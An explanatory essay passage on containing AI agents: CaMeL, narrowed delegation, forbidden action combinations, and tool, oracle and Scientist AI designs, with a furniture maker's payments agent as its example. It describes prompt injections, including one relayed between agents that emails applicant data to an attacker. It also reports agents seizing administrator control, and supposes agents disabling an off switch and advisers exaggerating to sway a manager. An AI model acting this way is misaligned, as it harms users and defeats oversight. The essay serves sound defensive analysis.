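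The limits so far let an agent read a stranger's email and then decide what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the email from influencing that decision. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
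2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and uses the tools.
3. When the task requires reading outside text, a separate "quarantined" model extracts what the program needs, such as an amount. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from that data keeps a record of where it came from.
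5. Before each use of a tool, a security rule checks the action, the data and the labels, and allows or denies it.

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account and pays. A hidden instruction in the invoice to change the bank details has no effect, because the program has no step for that and the quarantined model cannot add one. The invoice could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong amount. The last check could catch this with a rule that requires the account number to come from the company's own records and the amount to match the purchase order.

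Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured what the separation achieves on its own. They switched off the security rules, divided AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
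| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all the attacks without help, so CaMeL had little left to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on this resistance, because the attacks were fixed, and attackers who adapted to the model have had some success against every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

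CaMeL makes agents less capable. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a page missing from an invoice can write to the supplier, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Sometimes a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the error.

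CaMeL may also run a program for an hour before a security rule stops it for lacking a required approval. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that, before a program runs, examines every path it could take. The check can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends a description of the problem to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program. The software simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it may reject some safe programs.

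### Passing limits to sub-agents

If the payments agent starts a sub-agent to chase missing paperwork, the sub-agent should not receive the power to pay. South and colleagues propose that users give agents a delegation token, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. The token refers to two other tokens that identify the user and the agent. It can specify where services can check whether the user has revoked it, and it can have an expiry date, after which it stops working even if nobody has revoked it. A bank or supplier that receives a command can then confirm who authorised the agent and reject anything outside the token's scope.

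Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that existing protocols can record a chain of delegation without narrowing the permissions at each step. In his design, a permission lists the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions that it must not perform. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, software works out the sub-agent's permitted actions $A$ and forbidden combinations $X$ from its parent's permission and its own role:

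$$A_{\text{sub}} = A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{role}} \qquad\qquad X_{\text{sub}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

The sub-agent can take only the actions that both the payments agent's permissions and the paperwork role allow, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. The same applies to resources and data. If the payments agent can read and pay invoices, and the paperwork role allows reading invoices and sending email, the sub-agent can only read invoices. If the company wants the sub-agent to email suppliers, it must also give the payments agent permission to send email.

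Spending limits also have to carry over to sub-agents. If each of ten sub-agents received a new $10,000 allowance, together they could spend $100,000. In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent inherits what its parent has already spent, so if the payments agent has used $6,000 of its $10,000, the sub-agent starts with at most $4,000. Sub-agents working at the same time would also need to share one allowance.

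Narrow permissions do not stop one agent from misleading another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched information about job applicants from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third was responsible for sending a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator pasted it into its request to the third. The third agent trusted the whole request as an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way.

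The proposed solution sends instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps outside data from entering the instructions. This stopped all the attacks. It lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction leads it to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to read invoices, write reports and email the auditor, so checking each step separately reveals nothing wrong.

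In one experiment, 80 volunteers decided whether to approve requests like this. People who saw an ordinary approval request allowed 55.0 per cent of the unsafe actions. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions allowed 32.5 per cent. A third group saw the same facts with an explanation of how the earlier steps led to the present one, and allowed 24.2 per cent. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance. The volunteers given the explanation also took about twice as long over each decision as those given the ordinary request, so using such explanations is impractical for hundreds of payments a day.

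Software can restrict some actions by tracking where each file came from. When Hossain and colleagues set their tracking software to block actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

Muruaga's design instead records the types of action an agent has taken and blocks any that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, an agent that has read confidential data could not then send a message outside the company. He tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark by inserting the attacker's command himself after the agent's first legitimate step, so the result did not depend on whether the model could resist the attack. In the banking tasks, attempts to send money to the attacker succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time without his limits and never with them. The success rate for attempts to alter a scheduled payment fell from 87.5 to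 12.5 per cent.

The limits also blocked legitimate work. Without them, the agent completed 68.8 per cent of banking tasks. With them, it completed 58.8 per cent when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions and 50.0 per cent when nobody could. Across the whole benchmark, the limits reduced completion by 8.6 percentage points with approval available and 13.9 points without it.

Someone has to think of each forbidden combination of actions in advance. On another benchmark, Muruaga's full list blocked all attempts to steal data, but when he removed a single pair of actions, 39.9 per cent of attempts succeeded. His software also doesn't keep its record between sessions, so an agent can read a file in one session and send it in the next.

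### Bad decisions inside the limits

Most of the attacks that got through on AgentDojo used the same type of action as the agent's real task. If an agent has to change one scheduled payment, a limit on types of action that permits this change also permits a harmful one. Muruaga leaves checks on the details of each command to other tools, such as Progent, which sets conditions on amounts and recipients. Even with those checks, the payments agent could make permitted but unwise decisions, such as missing early-payment discounts or paying one supplier before another for a bad reason.

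Tighter rules would leave the agent fewer bad choices, but also less to decide. If the company specified the date, amount and account for every payment, a simple program could do the job. The company uses an agent because it wants to delegate some decisions, and permission limits cannot guarantee that the agent makes them well.

### When the enforcement fails

Permissions restrict an agent regardless of its goals only if the agent cannot change or bypass the software that enforces them. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), this guarantee requires that every path to an action include a correct check, that the signing keys stay secure, and that the action that runs be identical to the one checked.

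Each of these methods can fail. One version of Progent, which runs as a separate service that agents reach over a network, cannot check tools built into the agent. CaMeL's interpreter sometimes loses track of how outside data has influenced a value and treats the value as trusted. Yan built a classifier to sort tools for rules such as "never delete anything", and it missed 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

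An agent may also have a reason to attack the software that enforces its limits. If it values only cleared invoices, a $10,000 cap gets in its way much as a shutdown would. The OpenAI agents that took administrator-level control of an internal service in 2026 show that this is a practical concern. The finance manager should keep the cap at the bank, where the agent's passwords don't let it change the limit. The agent could still send her a persuasive email asking for a higher one.

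### Compared with an off switch

Permission limits repair several of the failures that make an off switch unreliable, but they share others:

| Failure of an off switch | What permission limits do about it |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices the trouble in time | They block forbidden actions and cap losses before anyone notices, but miss errors inside the limits |
| Nobody able and entitled acts | An automatic refusal needs nobody to act, but an approval request still depends on someone's judgment |
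| The stop does not reach every sub-agent | They help if each sub-agent inherits the limits, or if the bank or another service enforces them |
| The system interferes | Its goals do not matter unless it can change the limits, get round them or persuade someone to loosen them |
| Stopping costs too much | They can block one action while other work continues, but they delay some legitimate work every day |
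| The system leaves its role while switched on | They prevent this wherever the company has turned the role into precise rules |
| Other people run their own copies | They do not help, because whoever runs a copy sets its permissions |

Damage grows until somebody presses the off switch. The biggest advantage of a cap is that it limits losses in advance, so the company knows roughly how much it could lose in a day, even if the finance manager is on holiday.

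Limits also make it harder for a system's role to grow unnoticed in small steps. With Progent, each new power requires an approval, which the company can record and later withdraw without stopping payments. But if the finance manager approves every request, the role grows just as it would without limits. She will also be under pressure to loosen the limits, because she sees the delays every day and rarely sees the losses the limits prevent.

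An agent that stays within its limits may still need stopping, for instance if it keeps paying the wrong supplier $9,000 a day. The limits reduce the losses if the finance manager stops it late, and they give her more time to notice the problem. She can also use refused commands to decide when to check the agent. If it normally has one command refused a week and then has fifty refused in an hour, it has probably developed a fault or read something it should not have trusted.

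## Systems that only advise or do one narrow job

Permission limits block some of the commands of an agent that can act. The furniture maker could instead use a system built without any ability to pay. It would read the invoices and tell the finance manager which ones to pay, and she would send the money herself. Or the company could divide the work among several small programs that each do one job.

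The people who propose such systems want to change the system's goals as well as its list of available commands. A system with no goal beyond the present question should have no reason to resist being switched off, unlike an agent with a long-running goal.

### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes the passage in which he used Google Maps as his example. The software plans routes far better than he can, but it has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and if he dislikes it, he can change the settings and get another.

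Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical system whose task is to prevent human suffering, and which comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If killing everyone scored higher, an agent would do it, whereas a tool would list it as the top option and a person would reject it.

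A tool may score the options but may not choose which one to carry out. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from it, because it is instructed only to work out what would maximise a given quantity, not to maximise it. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, because a program that isn't trying to achieve anything with its answer loses nothing if somebody stops it halfway.

An oracle also only answers questions, but some versions have a goal, such as being accurate, and their owners have to confine them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists problems that Bostrom raised with oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle could manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. One that forecasts the furniture maker's bank balance, for example, would be right more often if nobody paid any bills. It would also have a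 reason to stay on, so removing a system's ability to act doesn't remove every motive to resist shutdown. It also matters whether training has given the system a stake in what happens after it answers.

### The pressure to let a tool act

Gwern's own objection is that people won't be satisfied with tools. Drivers want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. Leaving the action to a person also limits the speed of the whole process. If the person takes a share $h$ of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most $1/h$. In Gwern's example, a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so a faster machine can at most double the system's speed.

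Suppose software takes one minute to prepare a payment and the finance manager takes three to check and send it. Removing the manager would cut the total from four minutes to one, while making the software instantaneous would only cut it to three. The company might therefore remove her even if the software made somewhat more mistakes than she does.

Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. A researcher who picks each experiment based on the last one usually learns more than a researcher with a fixed plan. An agent can also act as a tool by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has learned when not to act. This argument is strong on what agents could achieve but weaker on where intelligence comes from, since language models get much of their knowledge from learning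 to predict a fixed collection of text.

A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the most useful resources for carrying it out. If the furniture maker asked for the cheapest way to pay two hundred suppliers, an honest answer might be to connect the software to the bank.

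*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisits Karnofsky's view that tools should be the default picture of how advanced AI would work. The market has instead moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* says that developers are trying to turn their systems into agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the best-known attempt to build a powerful AI system that isn't an agent, agreed in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding and building agents. Customers have kept buying them during a year of serious incidents. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had done things that would count as crimes if a human did them.

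However, the pressure is weaker for some decisions than for others. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. This seems right when a decision doesn't have to be quick. The furniture maker gains a lot from software that can send 4,000 payments an hour, but very little from software that can choose a new main timber supplier in a second, because the company makes that choice only every few years.

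### Many narrow services

Drexler's alternative to a general agent is a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task. Developing new services can itself be a service, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted without any one system deciding what to pursue. In his example, a language translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but its only job is to translate the text it is given.

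In this model, people choose the services' tasks. Drexler expects less self-preservation because intelligence can serve almost any goal, including small goals that end quickly, such as matching one invoice to one purchase order.

Services that are harmless separately could still behave like an agent together. Suppose the furniture maker has one service that reads invoices, one that schedules payments and one that writes the finance manager's weekly report. The company adds a program that adjusts all three to clear as many invoices as possible. When the reports are blunt, the manager gets worried and uses the off switch to pause payments one week in five. When they are soothing, she pauses payments one week in twenty. If the company clears 500 invoices in a normal week and none in a paused one, it averages 400 a week with blunt reports and 475 with soothing ones. The program therefore settles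 on soothing reports. The combined system makes her use the off switch less, even though none of the three services has a goal that involves it.

Drexler argues that a system of services is not the same as an agent that maximises utility, but he also calls for more study of how to avoid emergent agent-like behaviour. In this example, the trouble comes from adjusting every service to improve one overall result. The company could avoid it by judging the report writer only on accuracy, though it would then clear fewer invoices.

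He is also optimistic that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, because he thinks collusion is easy to disrupt. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated on a large scale, but they were general agents with a shared message board, so they aren't a fair test of narrow services. Their cooperation still suggests that a company should be careful about letting its services exchange messages freely.

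### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities. It would work roughly as follows:

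1. Software rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. "Our bank account has changed" becomes "An email said that the supplier's bank account has changed". Only things like measurements and mathematical proofs go in as facts.
2. A neural network learns to explain these records. To explain the email, it has to estimate the probability that the account really has changed, along with other possible causes, such as fraud.
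3. A user asks how likely some statement is in a given situation. The system answers with a probability and can list the statements that support it.

If four suppliers really change banks in one year and thieves send forged notices in the names of two others, the predictor should give each notice a 4 in 6, or 67 per cent, chance of being genuine when there is no other evidence. It should give this estimate even if a different one would please the finance manager or save the company money.

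The interviewer at 80,000 Hours compared Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Scientist AI's designers try to achieve the same indifference by training it on a fixed set of data. They never reward it, or choose one version over another, based on what its answers cause people to do. A predictor trained this way gets no reward for an answer that keeps it running. It also keeps no memory between questions, so a shutdown doesn't interrupt a longer project.

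Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what it predicts. Suppose that if it gives a supplier a 90 per cent chance of going bankrupt, customers will leave and the chance will become 90 per cent. If it predicts 10 per cent, they will stay and the chance will be 10 per cent. Both predictions would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, and the choice could determine whether the supplier goes bankrupt. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability on the assumption that the answer has no effect on the world. In their newer design, a separate program chooses between such answers, using rules that people can inspect.

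### How strong the safety case is

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a hidden agenda. They suppose that a filter withholds answers that the predictor itself estimates to be too risky. They call a predictor dangerous if its remaining answers would still raise the risk of some chosen harm by more than a set amount. One such harm is a loss of people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. They prove that

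$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If we group randomly initialised networks by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. When $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 important replies to each. If each of the 10,000 errors had a 1 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's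 errors are often related. A single false generalisation, such as that gentle messages are always harmless, could cause thousands of misjudgments at once and be vastly more likely than 10,000 independent errors.

Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly. Researchers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that $R$ is small. The argument that $C$ is small is more convincing, because training that never rewards real-world effects does not directly favour harmful ones.

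Even a perfectly honest predictor could cause harm through many answers that each seem safe enough. The filter measures risk in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm. Suppose the probability starts at 0.01 per cent and each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds. If these increases add together, 100 answers raise the probability to about 69 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, or check separately, that the total risk stays within the limit.

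Gwern raises a different worry, that a very capable tool would need to search and plan internally, and that this internal planner could start pursuing dangerous goals. Scientist AI does involve some search. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, it might propose steps of a proof and estimate whether each is true. This needn't be dangerous, since a search can aim to answer a question without aiming for any outcome in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner would have to either appear in the system's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They admit that the system might have beliefs it cannot put into words, which its explanations would not reveal.

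These arguments are about a system that nobody has finished building yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that rewrites the training text must do, but doesn't provide a complete method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products' first job will be to check the actions of other companies' agents and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

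### Turning predictions into actions

A short program could turn a predictor into an agent by listing possible actions, using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carrying out the best one, and repeating. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could do this, deliberately or not. Bengio now plans to build an agentic version in which the same network would estimate an action's chances of success and of harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

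Honesty alone would not stop such an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the program's goal is to clear every invoice by Friday. The predictor truthfully estimates an 80 per cent chance of success if the finance manager's button works and 95 per cent if somebody disconnects it. A program that picks the action most likely to succeed will disconnect the button, even though the predictor has no goal of staying on. The harm check can prevent this only if its designers count disabling the switch as a harm and the predictor identifies every way of doing so.

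If the furniture maker uses the predictor only to answer questions, an off switch is simple to use because there are no payments in progress or sub-agents to track down. The switch still lets the company stop the system if it makes a serious error, falls into the wrong hands or turns out to have a goal after all. If the company has connected the predictor to a program that acts on its answers, the switch must stop that program too. Stopping an adviser can also cause problems once people have lost the skill it replaced, which Gwern thinks happens to drivers who follow GPS directions.

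### When advice settles the decision

Leaving the final decision to a person stops an adviser from carrying out actions outside its role, but the adviser may still make most of the decision. Suppose 60 timber companies bid for the furniture maker's business. An AI adviser rejects 57 and recommends three, and the finance manager chooses one and signs the contract. If the adviser compared the companies only on price, she may never hear of the one that always delivers on time.

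benjosaur, in *Does the human still make the decision?*, describes the same problem in government, where rules say that officials must not delegate decisions to AI. When the public comments on a proposed law, an AI system can sort thousands of responses by theme. This looks like clerical work, but the themes shape which policies ministers later consider reasonable. Summaries have a similar effect, since two can both be accurate and still lead the reader to different conclusions. Stuart Armstrong, as Gwern reports, adds that a tool's summary might not mention a drawback that people would care about.

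None of this requires an adviser that tries to manipulate anyone, but the wrong training could produce one. Suppose paying a supplier early would save $200, and the finance manager follows a plain report 60 per cent of the time and an exaggerated one 90 per cent of the time. An adviser that is rewarded for the money saved earns an average of $120 with plain reports and $180 with exaggerated ones, so it learns to exaggerate. Drexler proposes having advisers predict the result of each possible action, without rewarding them for the action the client takes. An adviser that claimed a saving of $400 would then just be making a wrong prediction. He warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

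A company that wants an adviser to stay in its role therefore has to say which judgments the adviser may make, as well as which actions it may take. Benjosaur points out that automating a step takes nothing away from people if there is only one correct way to do it, such as forwarding a report to a certain address. The furniture maker could let its adviser add up the bids and remove any that arrived late, but have the finance manager decide how much reliability matters compared with price.

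She can also check invoices the adviser doesn't flag. If she reads only the flagged ones, she may never find out what it has missed. Suppose it flags 10 of each day's 200 invoices, and 5 per cent of the others have problems. If she reads 10 of the others at random each day, she has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a problem on the first day and about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one within five days.
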